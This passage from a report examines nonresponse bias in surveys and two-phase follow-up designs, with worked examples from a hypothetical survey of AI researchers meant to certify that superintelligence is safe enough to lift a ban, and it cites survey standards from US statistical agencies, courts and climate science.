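His main example is the 2016 US presidential election. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) puts the correlation between taking part in the surveys and voting for Trump at about −0.005. At that value, answers from 2.3 million people, about 1 percent of eligible voters, would estimate Trump's share no better than a random sample of about 400 who all replied truthfully. By the propensity formula, a correlation that size arises if Trump voters are just 10 percent less likely to respond than other voters. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) finds that the problem continued in 2024, in a large poll whose organisers picked respondents to resemble the electorate. In the biggest states, the effective sample was more than 99 percent smaller than the actual one.

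Meng could calculate the correlation because the election results showed how everybody had voted. Nobody will ever count the opinions of all AI researchers, so the organisers of a certification survey can only try a range of values for the correlation and see how much each would change the result.

Some statisticians think this framework has too much influence. Bradley and colleagues used it in 2021 to argue that two very large surveys of Covid vaccination in the United States reported smaller margins of error than a small Axios–Ipsos poll but were more biased. A reply, *Big data, big problems* (2021), points out that the correlation can rise without any change in who responds, that the framework leaves out errors other than sampling bias, and that no single number shows whether a survey is fit for every purpose. It adds that a biased survey can still be useful for tracking trends or deciding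 which regions need resources. This is a good defence of a weekly survey, but it doesn't help certification, where the organisers need the level of agreement on one occasion and where misreported answers would add to the error that the formula describes.

### What weighting can repair

Pollsters usually deal with nonresponse by weighting. They find a trait whose true share they know, such as employment in industry, and give more weight to respondents in underrepresented groups until the sample matches that share. Suppose the organisers can see from public profiles that 800 of the 2,000 invited researchers work in industry and 1,200 in academia. The 300 replies break down as follows. The last column assumes that in both sectors believers were three times as likely to answer as others.

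| Sector | Invited | Answered | Weight | Say "safe" | True agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Industry | 800 | 80 | 10 | 80% | 57% |
| Academia | 1,200 | 220 | 5.5 | 94% | 83% |
| Total, unweighted | 2,000 | 300 | | 90% | 73% |

Each industry respondent represents 10 people and each academic respondent 5.5. Weighting gives 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 94, or 88 percent. This improves the estimate by two points but leaves an error of more than 15, because the respondents in each group aren't typical of that group. Weighting corrects the balance between the groups but assumes that nonrespondents in each group think like the respondents. *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data* (2024) describes this kind of weighting as the dominant practice, although its assumption that nonrespondents are missing at random is implausible for a voluntary survey.

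Weighting can even make the estimate worse. If 95 percent of the industry respondents and 88 percent of the academics had said "safe" instead, the unweighted total would again be 90 percent, and weighting would raise it to 91. With the same threefold difference in replies, true agreement would be 77 percent, so weighting would move the result away from the truth. Dominitz and Manski note that a 1998 analysis had already shown that conventional weighting can increase bias, and they call weighting "useless" when a pollster knows nothing about how nonrespondents think.

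The weighted survey would also look more trustworthy than it is. Pollsters often report the statistician Leslie Kish's effective sample size, which measures the precision lost when respondents have unequal weights. Here it would be 275, a small loss from 300. As *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) explains, Kish's figure, unlike Meng's, doesn't address the selection bias that remains after weighting. A reader who sees "effective sample size 275" could easily mistake it for Meng's figure.

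Weighting ESPAI would change its results little. A weighted median always lies between the medians of its groups. For the probability of extremely bad outcomes, Grace and colleagues report a median of 5 percent in both industry and academia and in every region they list, so no choice of weights for sector or region would move it. On the direct question about extinction or similar disempowerment, respondents who had studied in Asia gave the higher median, so correcting for their underrepresentation could only raise the overall median or leave it unchanged. Raising the Asian share of the sample from 39 to 46 percent, the correction estimated in the last section, would change yes-or-no shares by only 1.4 points even if the two groups differ by 20 points.

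Weighting works better with traits that are more closely related to the opinion being surveyed. Organisers might look up which of the 2,000 invited researchers had signed the Statement on Superintelligence or a public letter against it, since both lists are public. If signatories made up 5 percent of the people invited and 15 percent of those who replied, the organisers would know that strong views had affected who answered, and could weight signatories back to 5 percent. But most researchers have signed nothing, and their private leanings would still be unknown.

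### Checking whether the replies are balanced

Statisticians have proposed measures to replace the response rate as a sign of quality. The best known is the R-indicator, which Barry Schouten, Fannie Cobben and Jelke Bethlehem presented in 2009. It uses known traits to estimate each person's response propensity and then measures how much those propensities vary:

R = 1 − 2 × (standard deviation of the response propensities)

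An R of 1 means everyone was equally likely to respond. In the weighting example, the rates are 10 percent in industry and 18.3 percent in academia, the standard deviation is about 0.04, and R is 0.92, which looks excellent. R is useful while a survey is still running, because organisers can see which groups are lagging and send them extra reminders.

The indicator only covers traits that the organisers can see. R also stays near 1 when few people answer, because the propensities are all low and can't vary much in absolute terms. If the organisers somehow knew everyone's opinion and k were 3, the propensities would be 18 and 6 percent and R would be 0.90, even though the survey's result would be 15 points too high. Dividing the standard deviation of the propensities by their average is less misleading at low response rates, but it still needs traits that predict opinion.

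Another common check compares early respondents with late ones, since people who answer only after several reminders probably resemble those who never answer. Suppose that 160 researchers answered after the invitation and 150 of them said "safe", as did 80 of the 90 who answered after a first reminder and 40 of the 50 who answered after a second. Agreement falls from 94 to 89 to 80 percent. If the nonrespondents resemble the last group, true agreement is 81.5 percent and the survey passes. If the decline continues and only 70 percent of them agree, true agreement is 73 percent and the survey fails. The last group is too small to show which is closer to the truth, because its 80 percent has a sampling margin of 11 points.

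A decline like that would be a clear warning, but its absence proves very little. Suppose that believers are about three times as likely as others to answer each mailing, and that after three mailings 18 percent of believers and 6 percent of the others have replied. The share saying "safe" would be 90.4 percent among people who answered the first mailing and 89.6 percent among those who answered the third. That difference is too small for a test to detect, because believers are overrepresented to nearly the same extent in both groups. The survey would still overstate the share by 15 points. Late respondents are a guide to the people who never answer only if both groups held back for the same reason.

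Olson, Feng and Witt (2008), in *When do nonresponse follow-ups improve or reduce data quality?*, asked whether people recruited with extraordinary effort give worse answers, a question they said had worried survey researchers for at least four decades without being answered. If such recruits do give worse answers, a gap between early and late respondents might arise because tired researchers clicked through the form after a fourth email. The gap is also harder to interpret in ESPAI because its reminders were packed into about a week, so many late respondents may just have been away.

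### Whether the response rate predicts the bias

Researchers can measure nonresponse bias when they know something about everyone they invited, for example from the invitation list or by matching people to official records. Robert Groves reviewed 30 such studies in 2006 and found that the nonresponse rate explained only about a tenth of the variation in bias. Groves and Peytcheva extended the analysis to 59 studies in *The impact of nonresponse rates on nonresponse bias* (2008). They found very little correlation between a survey's nonresponse rate and its bias, according to a later review by the US National Academies. If the relationship were simple, according to the review, organisers could remove bias just by putting more effort into getting answers.

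The weak correlation makes sense, because bias also depends on how much respondents and nonrespondents differ, and that gap can vary far more than the response rate. The gap varies even between questions in the same survey. In ESPAI, the shortage of respondents from Asia matters more for the forecast of when machines will outperform people than for the median chance of extremely bad outcomes, which is the same in every region. So the response rate alone doesn't show whether a particular result is biased. Groves, Schouten and many other survey researchers complained in *Issues Facing the Field* (2008) that the field and the public have nevertheless learned to treat response rates as a mark of quality.

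These findings give limited reassurance about a certification survey. Most of the surveys in the reviews had much higher response rates than ESPAI, so the reviews provide little evidence about surveys with response rates of 10 or 15 percent. The reviews also deal largely with facts that could be checked against records, which isn't possible for opinions about superintelligence. Finally, the answers to those surveys didn't determine what respondents could work on, as answers to a certification survey might.

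A high response rate limits how large k can be, because nobody can be more than 100 percent likely to answer. This limit holds without any evidence about behaviour. The table keeps the 2,000 invitations and the 90 percent agreement fixed and varies only the response rate.

| Response rate | Largest possible k | Lowest possible true agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15% | 58 | 13.5% |
| 30% | 24 | 27% |
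| 60% | 7.7 | 54% |
| 83% | 3 | 75% |

Doubling ESPAI's response rate would take a lot of effort and still leave the limit at 24, far above any k that a campaign or an employer could plausibly produce. The limit starts to exclude realistic cases only when well over half the researchers answer.

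## Questioning a random sample of those who did not answer

The invented survey's result holds only if at least 72 percent of the 1,700 researchers who did not answer think superintelligence will be safe. The organisers can find out only by asking them. Asking all 1,700 would be slow and expensive, but a random sample of a few hundred can represent the whole group.

In 1946, Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz, statisticians at the US Census Bureau, worked out how to question a random sample of the people who don't answer a survey. In their method, called two-phase follow-up, an organisation mails a questionnaire to a sample and lists the people who haven't replied by the deadline. It then draws a random subsample from that list and sends interviewers to question the people drawn. It stops contacting everyone else on the list and spends the savings on these interviews.

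Many organisations follow up every nonrespondent instead. Tam, Holmberg and Wang (2023), in *A note on the optimum allocation of resources to follow up unit nonrespondents*, call this the common practice of national statistical offices, which aim to maximise the response rate. They cite a Dutch survey in which the response rate rose by 12.5 points but the bias also grew, by 0.1 to 0.5 points. General reminders tend to bring in people who were nearly willing to answer anyway. Carlson (2015), in *Optimal Sampling Fractions for Two-Phase Sampling for Nonresponse in the Real World*, argues that pursuing a random subsample is more likely to reduce bias than trying to persuade the next easiest cases.

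### Combining the two phases

Hansen and Hurwitz's estimate gives the people who answered and the people who didn't their true shares of the sample. Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2009), in *Estimation of Mean in Presence of Non Response Using Exponential Estimator*, state it in symbols. If n people receive the questionnaire, n₁ answer and n₂ do not, then

estimate = (n₁ × mean of the first answers + n₂ × mean of the follow-up answers) / n

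Suppose the organisers of the invented survey draw 400 of the 1,700 silent researchers and pursue them hard. Of the 400, 280 answer, and 168 of those (60 percent) say that superintelligence will be safe. The estimate is

(300 × 90% + 1,700 × 60%) / 2,000 = 64.5%

The survey no longer passes. Researchers who would say "safe" were about five times as likely as the others to answer the original email.

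Each follow-up answer has to count for about six people, since 280 researchers are standing in for 1,700. If the organisers pooled all 580 answers without these weights, they would count 438 "safe" answers, or 75.5 percent, and announce that the survey had cleared the 75 percent threshold.

The weights also make the estimate less precise. When the invitation list is much longer than the sample, the variance that Singh and colleagues give comes to

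variance = S² / n + (w − 1) × W × S₂² / n

S² is the variance of opinion among everyone on the list, which for a yes-or-no question is p(1 − p). S₂² is the same variance among the people who don't answer the first time, and W is their share of the list. Each person in the subsample represents w of the people who didn't answer, here 1,700 / 400 = 4.25. The first term is the error the organisers would have if everyone answered the first time, and the second is the error added by following up with only some of those who didn't.

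If all 400 sampled nonrespondents had answered and 60 percent had said "safe", the sampling margin would have been 4.1 points. Pursuing all 1,700 nonrespondents makes w equal to 1, so the second term vanishes and the margin falls to 2.1 points. By sampling, the organisers therefore have 1,300 fewer difficult people to pursue, but their margin is two points wider.

### When some of the subsample stays silent

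The formula assumes that everyone in the subsample answers. *Non-response follow-up for business surveys* (2022), a paper from Statistics Canada, calls this a strong assumption that is no longer realistic, because people and businesses have become more reluctant to respond. In the invented survey, 120 of the 400 people in the subsample did not answer. Treating the 280 who did as a random sample of everyone who did not answer the original survey widens the margin of error to 4.9 points, but nobody knows whether they are a random sample.

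The organisers can calculate worst-case bounds again for the 120 who still did not answer. If all 120 would have said "no", agreement among the original nonrespondents is 168 out of 400, or 42 percent. If all would have said "safe", it is 288 out of 400, or 72 percent. Combining each figure with the first answers puts true agreement between 49.2 and 74.7 percent, compared with 13.5 to 98.5 percent before the follow-up. The upper bound is just short of 75 percent, but it has a sampling margin of about 4 points, so the organisers can't quite rule out a pass.

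The new range is 25.5 points wide, which is again the nonresponse rate, once the organisers calculate it with the weights. Carlson's formula gives a response rate of

15% + 85% × 280 / 400 = 74.5%

The 400 researchers the organisers followed up represent the 1,300 they did not, because the organisers chose between them at random, regardless of their opinions. The 1,300 therefore do not count as refusals, even though only 580 of the 2,000 researchers, or 29 percent, ever answered.

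Passing is harder to prove. For the lower bound to reach 75 percent, at least 290 of the 400 would have to answer and say "safe". If 90 percent of those who answered said "safe", as in the first phase, 322 would have to answer, which is a follow-up response rate of about 80 percent.

### How often interviewers succeed

The General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, introduced a two-phase design in 2004 (Smith 2006, *The Subsampling of Nonrespondents on the 2004 General Social Survey*). After about ten weeks of fieldwork, interviewers had completed 2,162 interviews, and another 2,171 people had not yet responded but still might. The organisers kept a random half of this second group, 1,086 cases, and dropped the rest. For about ten more weeks, interviewers pursued that half, together with 143 people who had started the interview or made an appointment. Smith explains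 that such a design makes it possible to visit more often and to use the best interviewers and "converters" who specialise in persuading reluctant people.

The second phase added 650 interviews, bringing the total to 2,812 and the weighted response rate to 70.4 percent. The new respondents were more likely than the earlier ones to work full time, to have a college degree and a high household income, and to live in a big city, as one would expect of busy people. They were also more likely to be Democrats, so relying on the first phase alone would have biased estimates of political opinion as well. The two groups did not differ significantly in gender, race or marital status, so an organiser who checked only those traits would have missed the other differences.

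Other surveys have had less success with the people they pursued. Smith reports that interviewers got answers from 40 percent of the subsample in a 1995 Chicago survey on health and social life. They also got answers from 40 percent in a round of the National Survey of Family Growth, which had changed its incentives and used its most productive interviewers for the subsample. The 70 percent in the invented survey is therefore optimistic. If 40 percent had answered, and 60 percent of them had still said "safe", the estimate would still be 64.5 percent, but the range would run from 33.9 to 84.9 percent.

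Persuading people to respond has probably become harder since then. The General Social Survey had a weighted response rate of 44.6 percent for its main sample in 2024, according to NORC, the research organisation at the University of Chicago that runs it. That year's contact plan included couriered reminders and a postcard offering an in-person interview to people who had been invited to answer online.

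The American Community Survey does much better. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Supporting Statement*, it has a second phase in which interviewers visit a sample of households in person. Smith reports that in trials in 2000 and 2001, mail and telephone together got answers from 60 percent of households, and visits to a subsample of the rest raised the weighted response rate to 95.9 percent. But the law requires households to answer that survey. A government could likewise require the researchers it licensed under a ban to fill in a form. It would then have everyone's answers but could not tell which were honest, and researchers asked whether their own work is safe might answer strategically.

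### Reaching researchers who ignored an email

Researchers who ignored an invitation and several reminders will probably ignore another email, so the second phase needs a different approach. Organisers could offer several hundred dollars instead of $50 and ask only the question that the law depends on, worded exactly as in the first phase. They could telephone the researcher's office or ask for a short video call. They could also find out which conferences the 400 plan to attend and look for them there. They would have to question those 400 rather than whoever stops at a survey stand, because people who stop have selected themselves.

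The sponsor may matter more in a certification survey than it seemed to in AI Impacts' trials of logos, because a researcher who believes the organisers want a particular answer has a reason to refuse. A national statistics office might be acceptable to both sides as sponsor, or the ban's supporters and opponents could sign the letter jointly.

There is little evidence on how well these methods work with AI researchers. The ESPAI pilot showed that payment helps at the first invitation, but it did not test payment on people who had already declined to answer. Some of the best evidence comes from an older survey of AI experts.

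### The 28 experts Müller and Bostrom pressed

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report a survey they carried out in 2012 and 2013. They asked when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and how good or bad the long-run result would be. To get a high response rate, they asked only four main questions and three about the respondent. They also sent two reminders. The table gives the results for each of the four groups they invited.

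| Group | Invited | Answered | Response rate | Average probability of an existential catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 18% |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 | 65% | 24% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 250 | 26 | 10% | 6% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 8% |

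Müller had organised the first conference, and both men had helped organise the two conferences that made up the second group, so people in both groups knew who was writing to them. The group with the highest response rate had also heard about the survey in person, about ten days before the email arrived. The Greek researchers were contacted through a mailing list, without a personal link. Personal contact and a familiar sender probably raised the response rates, but people who travel to a conference on artificial general intelligence are also more interested in the question than most.

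The groups with the highest response rates also gave the highest probabilities of catastrophe. The average across all respondents was 18 percent. Weighting each group by the number invited instead of the number who replied would lower it to about 12 percent.

Müller and Bostrom also worried about the opposite problem, that people who thought human-level AI unlikely or the whole idea confused would be less likely to respond. Their invitation to the most cited authors had asked for an answer "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI's ambitions since his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do* and had given a keynote speech at the 2011 conference, still refused, and let them publish his reply: "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." He thought any discussion of imminent superintelligence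 was misguided and ignored the failure of all work in AI, and that even drawing up such a questionnaire was biased and a waste of time.

They randomly selected 28 people who hadn't answered, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most cited authors, and pressed them by personal email to reply, explaining that this would help in understanding the bias. They left out the general intelligence group, which they thought was already biased the other way, and the Greek group, because they couldn't tell who in it had answered. Three people replied, one from the conference and two from the most cited authors.

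Müller and Bostrom compared the three with the earlier respondents only on dates. The two respondents from the cited-authors group put an even chance of human-level AI at 2025 on average, 25 years earlier than that group's median. The conference participant gave a date decades later than the conference group's median of 2048. (The two published differences imply 2083 and 2103, so one must be wrong.) Müller and Bostrom said the sample was too small for a confident judgment, but that they had found no support for the worry that nonrespondents expected human-level AI to arrive later.

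They were right to be cautious, and the second half of the sentence gives very little information. For the most cited authors, the follow-up raised the weighted response rate from 29 to 37 percent. The possible share of that group answering yes to a yes-or-no question would therefore still span 63 points, compared with 71 before the follow-up. The 25 who still did not respond may include everyone who agreed with Dreyfus. The follow-up also used the same medium as the invitation and, as far as the paper reports, offered no payment, so it was closer to a third reminder than to a second phase.

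Dreyfus refused because he rejected the question, and no payment would have changed that. A researcher who thinks "superintelligence" is a confused notion can't honestly say that it will be safe or that it won't. The form should let respondents answer that the notion is confused, and the treaty should specify beforehand whether that answer counts against lifting the ban.

### Paying different amounts at random

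A second phase would be a good place to run the experiment AI Impacts suggests, paying some people far more than $50. Suppose the organisers offer $200 to a random half of the 400 and $1,000 to the rest, and get the same 280 answers as before.

| Offer | Pursued | Answered | Say "safe" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $200 | 200 | 110 (55%) | 73 (66%) |
| $1,000 | 200 | 170 (85%) | 95 (56%) |

The two halves were chosen by lottery, so they should contain the same mix of people. Anyone who would answer for $200 would presumably also answer for $1,000. So about 110 of the 170 people who answered for $1,000 would have answered for $200, and about 73 of those would have said "safe". The other 60 answered only because of the larger sum, and 22 of them, or 37 percent, said "safe". The 30 who turned down $1,000 may well be even less likely to say "safe".

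The expensive half is also more useful alone than combined with the other half. With 85 percent answering, true agreement lies between 53.9 and 66.6 percent, and adding a sampling margin of nearly 6 points to the upper figure still leaves it below 75 percent. But the groups are small. A ten-point gap between groups of 110 and 170 answers could be chance, so organisers who wanted to rely on the pattern would need several times as many people.

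If the survey were repeated, high payments could lead more researchers to ignore the first email, because they would know that some people who ignored it last time received $1,000. The organisers could reduce this effect by promising everyone who answers the first email a ticket in a lottery for the same sum.

### What the money buys

Carlson compares costs using an invented example. A survey of 2,000 people gets 500 telephone interviews at $100 each, for $50,000. Sending interviewers to all 1,500 who didn't answer yields another 750 interviews at $500 each, for a total of $425,000. Sending them to a random third of those 1,500 yields 250 interviews, for a total of $175,000. Both designs have a response rate of 62.5 percent. The cheaper one is less precise because of its unequal weights. Its 750 interviews are only as precise as 568 equally weighted ones, compared with 1,250 for the full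 follow-up.

A certification survey can be compared with an emailed census in the same way. The table assumes that 15 percent of people answer an email for $50, that 70 percent of those pursued answer, and that pursuing each person costs $600 whether or not they answer.

| Design | Answers | Cost | Width of the range with no assumptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Email all 20,000 | 3,000 | $150,000 | 85 points |
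| Email all 20,000, then pursue all 17,000 who are silent | 14,900 | $10,350,000 | 25.5 points |
| Email a random 1,000, then pursue all 850 who are silent | 745 | $517,500 | 25.5 points |
| Email a random 2,000, then pursue 400 of the 1,700 who are silent | 580 | $255,000 | 25.5 points |

The census produces five times as many answers as the last design, but the organisers learn far less from it because 85 percent of the list has not answered. The smaller designs add sampling error, 3.5 points for the sample of 1,000 and 4.9 for the design in the last row, but this is small compared with the 60 points of uncertainty from nonresponse that they remove.

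The standard rule is to pursue one in every √(C₂ / C₁) people who did not answer, where C₁ is the cost of an answer in the first phase and C₂ the cost of one in the second. Carlson found that this rule still holds when part of the subsample refuses. In the last row, an answer costs $50 in the first phase and about $860 in the second, so the rule gives about one in four, close to the 400 that the organisers drew.

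That rule gives the smallest sampling error for a given budget, but certification organisers care more about narrowing the range. Getting a larger share of the people they pursue to answer narrows it, while pursuing more people does not. If the extra effort raised the share who answered from 70 to 85 percent, they would do better to pursue 200 people at $1,200 each than 400 at $600.

Tam and colleagues propose the opposite arrangement, in which everyone can receive a follow-up and the number of attempts depends on how readily similar people respond. Weights then correct for those who never answer. This suits the farm survey in their example, but it relies on the usual weighting assumption, which the two sides of a dispute over a ban would contest.

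### Recognising a follow-up that has failed

A failed follow-up can give the same estimate as a successful one. If only 40 of the 400 had answered, and 24 had said "safe", the estimate would again be 64.5 percent. But the range would run from 18.6 to 95.1 percent, barely narrower than before the follow-up. The organisers should therefore publish the subsample's response rate and the range alongside the estimate.

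A second sign, which can also appear among late replies in the first phase, is that agreement is still falling as the effort to get answers increases. If 70 percent of the people who answered the first phone call agree, but only 45 percent of those who held out for a larger payment do, the rate among the remaining refusers may well be even lower.

The organisers also need to know whether the drop from 90 to 60 percent comes from the change in people or the change in method. A researcher might answer more cautiously on a video call than on a web form. The organisers could check this by questioning 100 of the original 300 respondents again with the second-phase method. If 90 percent of them still say "safe", the method made little difference. If only 75 percent do, some of the drop is not due to differences between the people who answered in each phase.

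Time can have the same effect, because ten weeks of fieldwork is long enough for an accident at an AI company, or a new model, to change many researchers' minds between the first phase and the second. Mather (2024), a statistician at Statistics Canada, studies a design in which cheap reminders go to the whole sample at the same time as interviewers work on a random subset. Her initial results suggest substantial savings without much loss of quality. A certification survey would benefit from the overlap even without the savings, because both groups would be answering in the same weeks.

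## Survey standards and precedents from statistics agencies, courts and climate science

Governments and courts already rely on surveys that many people did not answer, and they have rules for doing so. Their experience suggests how much nonresponse an official body will accept and what it expects in return.

### What US statistical agencies must do below 80 percent

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal statistics, requires agencies to follow 20 standards whenever they run a survey. OMB's *Standards and Guidelines for Statistical Surveys* (2006) gives best-practice guidelines for each standard. The standard on response requires agencies to aim for "the highest practical rates of response" and to analyse nonresponse bias whenever there are signs of it, and its guidelines set numerical thresholds.

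| What the agency measures | Level | What the agency should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Response to the whole survey | Below 80% | Analyse nonresponse bias |
| Response to a single question | Below 70% | Check whether the missing answers are random |
| Share of the target population on the frame | Below 85% | Evaluate the potential bias |
| Response to a survey that will supply the frame for other surveys | Below 95% | Justify the lower rate |

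A response rate below 80 percent triggers scrutiny, but an agency can still publish a survey with a 50 percent rate if it has analyzed nonresponse bias. An agency that can't meet one of the standards must publicly explain why and what it is doing about it. The 80 percent figure appears in a guideline, but the federal committee on survey methods treats it as a requirement on its *Nonresponse Bias Subcommittee* page. The National Center for Education Statistics is stricter, and its *Statistical Standards* require staff to evaluate potential bias before they release data from a survey with a response rate below 85 percent.

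*Assessing nonresponse bias in the CE Interview Survey* reports one such analysis, which government statisticians carried out for a large survey of household spending. They found little meaningful bias in the spending estimates, even though the missing households were not a random selection. That fits the weak link between response rates and bias described earlier.

OMB does not seem to have replaced the 2006 rules. The National Academies' *Principles and Practices for a Federal Statistical Agency* (2025) lists no later amendment except a 2016 addendum on testing questions in interviews. The Census Bureau's *Statistical Quality Standards*, a page last revised in May 2026, still cites the 2006 rules. The government's online list, *Laws, Policies, and Guidance Relevant to the U.S. Federal Statistical System*, omits them, but that does not repeal them.

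ESPAI would fall far below the 80 percent line. It might also miss the line for coverage, because AI Impacts had working addresses for only 84.7 percent of the authors it had named in 2023. AI Impacts has already done much of what OMB suggests, such as comparing respondents with nonrespondents on traits visible in public records. An agency could therefore comply with the rules and still know very little about nonrespondents' opinions. For surveys with low response rates, however, OMB also suggests pursuing a random subsample of nonrespondents if an agency can't pursue them all, as in the two-phase design. NCES warns that such a follow-up is less useful if its own response rate is below 70 percent, which is exactly what the invented follow-up achieved.

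Two of OMB's rules would complicate ideas from earlier sections. The first affects the standing panel of researchers, who would answer the certification question only when a government asked for it. OMB has agencies multiply the response rates from each stage of a survey. If 40 percent of the invited researchers joined the panel and 80 percent of those answered the certification question, the overall response rate would be 32 percent. An organiser who reported 80 percent would leave out everyone who declined to join.

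A federal questionnaire also has to explain why the agency is collecting the information and how it plans to use it. A US agency running a certification survey could not be as vague about this as AI Impacts, and would have to state on the form that the answers could end the ban.

### What courts ask of a survey

The fourth edition of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a handbook on technical evidence for US judges, includes the *Reference Guide on Survey Research* (Diamond, Kugler and Druckman, 2025). Diamond and colleagues set no minimum response rate. They advise that how well a sample represents the population generally matters much more than its response rate, and that an expert who presents a survey should be ready with evidence of how nonresponse may have affected the results.

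The guide's 2000 edition was more specific. It quoted an old federal rule of thumb that a survey with a response rate above 90 percent was generally reliable, one below 75 percent called for greater scrutiny, and one below 50 percent deserved significant caution as a basis for precise figures. By that rule, every survey of AI researchers in this report's table of response rates would have needed significant caution.

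The current guide is stricter about the frame. Diamond and colleagues want a survey report to describe the target population, the sampling frame, the difference between them and the likely consequences of that difference. They consider including too many people a smaller problem than including too few, provided that the expert conducting the survey can identify those who belong. This would support AI Impacts' removal of the 472 people it had invited by mistake. As an example of a frame that leaves people out, the guide describes a survey about running shoes that questioned spectators and participants at running events. These people know far more about shoe designs than most buyers, and nobody could estimate how much this distorted the result. A survey of conference authors that leaves out most laboratory staff has a similar defect.

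For surveys used in court, Diamond and colleagues advise keeping both interviewers and respondents unaware of the survey's purpose and sponsor. In a case about prison censorship, a court threw out a survey of prison administrators because the questionnaire began by asking them to help defend the prison service. Concealing the purpose conflicts with OMB's rule on telling people how the government will use their answers. A certification survey's purpose would be public anyway, so the survey would have to follow OMB's rule and give up the blinding that courts value.

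A party to a lawsuit can commission a survey and choose not to present it if the results are unfavorable. Judges can reduce this problem by encouraging the two sides to agree on the questions and methods beforehand. In one New York case, a magistrate judge helped the parties negotiate the design of a joint survey, which a neutral firm carried out. Supporters and opponents of a ban could do the same.

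Courts can be flexible because they rarely need precise figures. Diamond and colleagues point out that an election pollster needs to distinguish 49 percent support from 51 percent, while a court in a trademark case needs to know whether about 20 percent of buyers are confused, as opposed to 5 or 40 percent. They conclude that a survey's accuracy should be judged by the precision its purpose requires. A certification survey with a 75 percent threshold is closer to an election poll, so a standard adequate for a trademark dispute would be too loose.

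### AAPOR's duty to disclose

AAPOR, the professional body that defines response rates, doesn't set a minimum response rate either. It expects all survey researchers, members or not, to follow *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), which its members amended in June 2026. The main duty is disclosure. When researchers release results, they must reveal enough about their methods for others to review and verify their claims, according to AAPOR's *Disclosure Standards*, which reproduce the 2021 text.

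Diamond and colleagues recommend that courts require a list of disclosures based on AAPOR's. It includes how many people were contacted, could not be reached, were ineligible and refused, along with the exact questions and any weighting. Readers can calculate the worst-case bounds from these counts. AAPOR has no legal power to enforce disclosure, but it can criticise people publicly. In 2009 it announced that Gilbert Burnham, who had led a survey of deaths in Iraq, had violated its code by refusing to disclose basic facts about his methods.

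A survey with a 10 percent response rate, a biased frame and a leading question can comply with AAPOR's disclosure rules if its organiser reports all three. A government would still have to decide whether to act on the result.

### When the law depends on scientific agreement

No law appears to make permission for an activity depend on the result of an expert survey. The closest examples are laws that depend on agreement among scientists but do not specify how to establish that agreement.

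Some US courts admit a scientific technique as evidence only if the relevant scientists generally accept it, and judges have used surveys to check this. Diamond and colleagues report that several courts found no general acceptance of the polygraph because surveys of scientists gave inconsistent results. In *People v. Williams* (2006), a New York court let an expert testify about the reliability of eyewitnesses, partly because psychologists in a survey had accepted the research. The survey compared the answers of more and less productive researchers, and the respondents seemed to be a distinguished group. But the comparison included only people who had replied, so it could not show what nonrespondents thought.

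The polygraph surveys also show that results depend on the question asked. Two surveys of an American society of psychophysiologists found that about 60 percent of respondents considered the polygraph useful when combined with other information, though one of the surveys had a response rate of only about 30 percent. In the 1990s, William Iacono and David Lykken surveyed a random sample of the society and got answers from about 90 percent. Only 36 percent of those respondents thought the most common type of polygraph test was scientifically sound. The higher response rate may explain some of the difference, but the surveys also asked different questions, and a researcher could believe both that a test is useful and that its theory is weak.

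Food law is a closer precedent for a ban with a consensus condition. Since 1958, US companies have been able to add a substance to food without the Food and Drug Administration's approval if qualified experts generally recognise it as safe. Companies establish this without polling toxicologists. Thomas Neltner and colleagues examined 451 of these safety decisions in 2013. Employees of the manufacturer had made 22 percent of them, employees of a consulting firm it had hired had made 13 percent, and panels chosen by the manufacturer or its consultants had made the rest. If a treaty required "broad scientific consensus" without saying how to measure it, the companies that wanted the ban lifted might end up measuring it themselves.

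A court may not settle whether experts agree that something is safe. In 2000 a federal judge rejected a challenge to the Food and Drug Administration's presumption that most genetically modified foods were generally recognized as safe by experts. The challengers had produced documents showing that experts disagreed, but the judge considered only the evidence the agency had when it adopted the policy in 1992, and deferred to its view.

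### The climate surveys

Politicians and campaigners often cite the finding that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet. One source is a survey that Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman published in 2009. Bart Verheggen and colleagues published a more detailed survey in 2014, and Krista Myers, Doran and colleagues repeated the original in 2021.

| Survey | Sampling frame | Invited | Answered | Agreement among all respondents | Agreement among specialists |
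| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doran and Zimmerman, 2009 | Earth scientists at universities and government research bodies, mostly in the US | 10,257 | 3,146 (31%) | 82% | 97% of 77 who mainly published on climate |
| Verheggen and colleagues, 2014 | Mostly authors of papers on climate change | about 6,550 | 1,868 (29%) | about 66% | 90% of those with more than ten climate papers |
| Myers and colleagues, 2021 | Earth scientists at similar institutions | about 10,900 | 2,780 (25%) | 91% | 99% of 153 confirmed climate experts |

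The surveys asked different questions. Doran and Zimmerman asked whether human activity was a "significant contributing factor" in changing global temperatures. Verheggen's team asked how much of the warming since the mid-twentieth century was due to greenhouse gases from human activity, and counted respondents who answered more than half. In the 2021 survey, the 99 percent agreed that the Earth was warming mostly because of human activity.

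In the *Wall Street Journal* in 2014, Joseph Bast of the Heartland Institute, which opposes climate regulation, and the climatologist Roy Spencer objected that the 2009 survey's 97 percent came from 79 specialists (two of whom had not answered the second question) out of 3,146 respondents, and that most sceptics would also have said yes to such a mild question. The objection to the question is fair, and later surveys avoided the problem by asking about the main cause. The small number of specialists is less of a problem in itself, because few existed. But Doran and Zimmerman identified the specialists from their answers to the survey, so nobody knows how many others were invited but did not respond.

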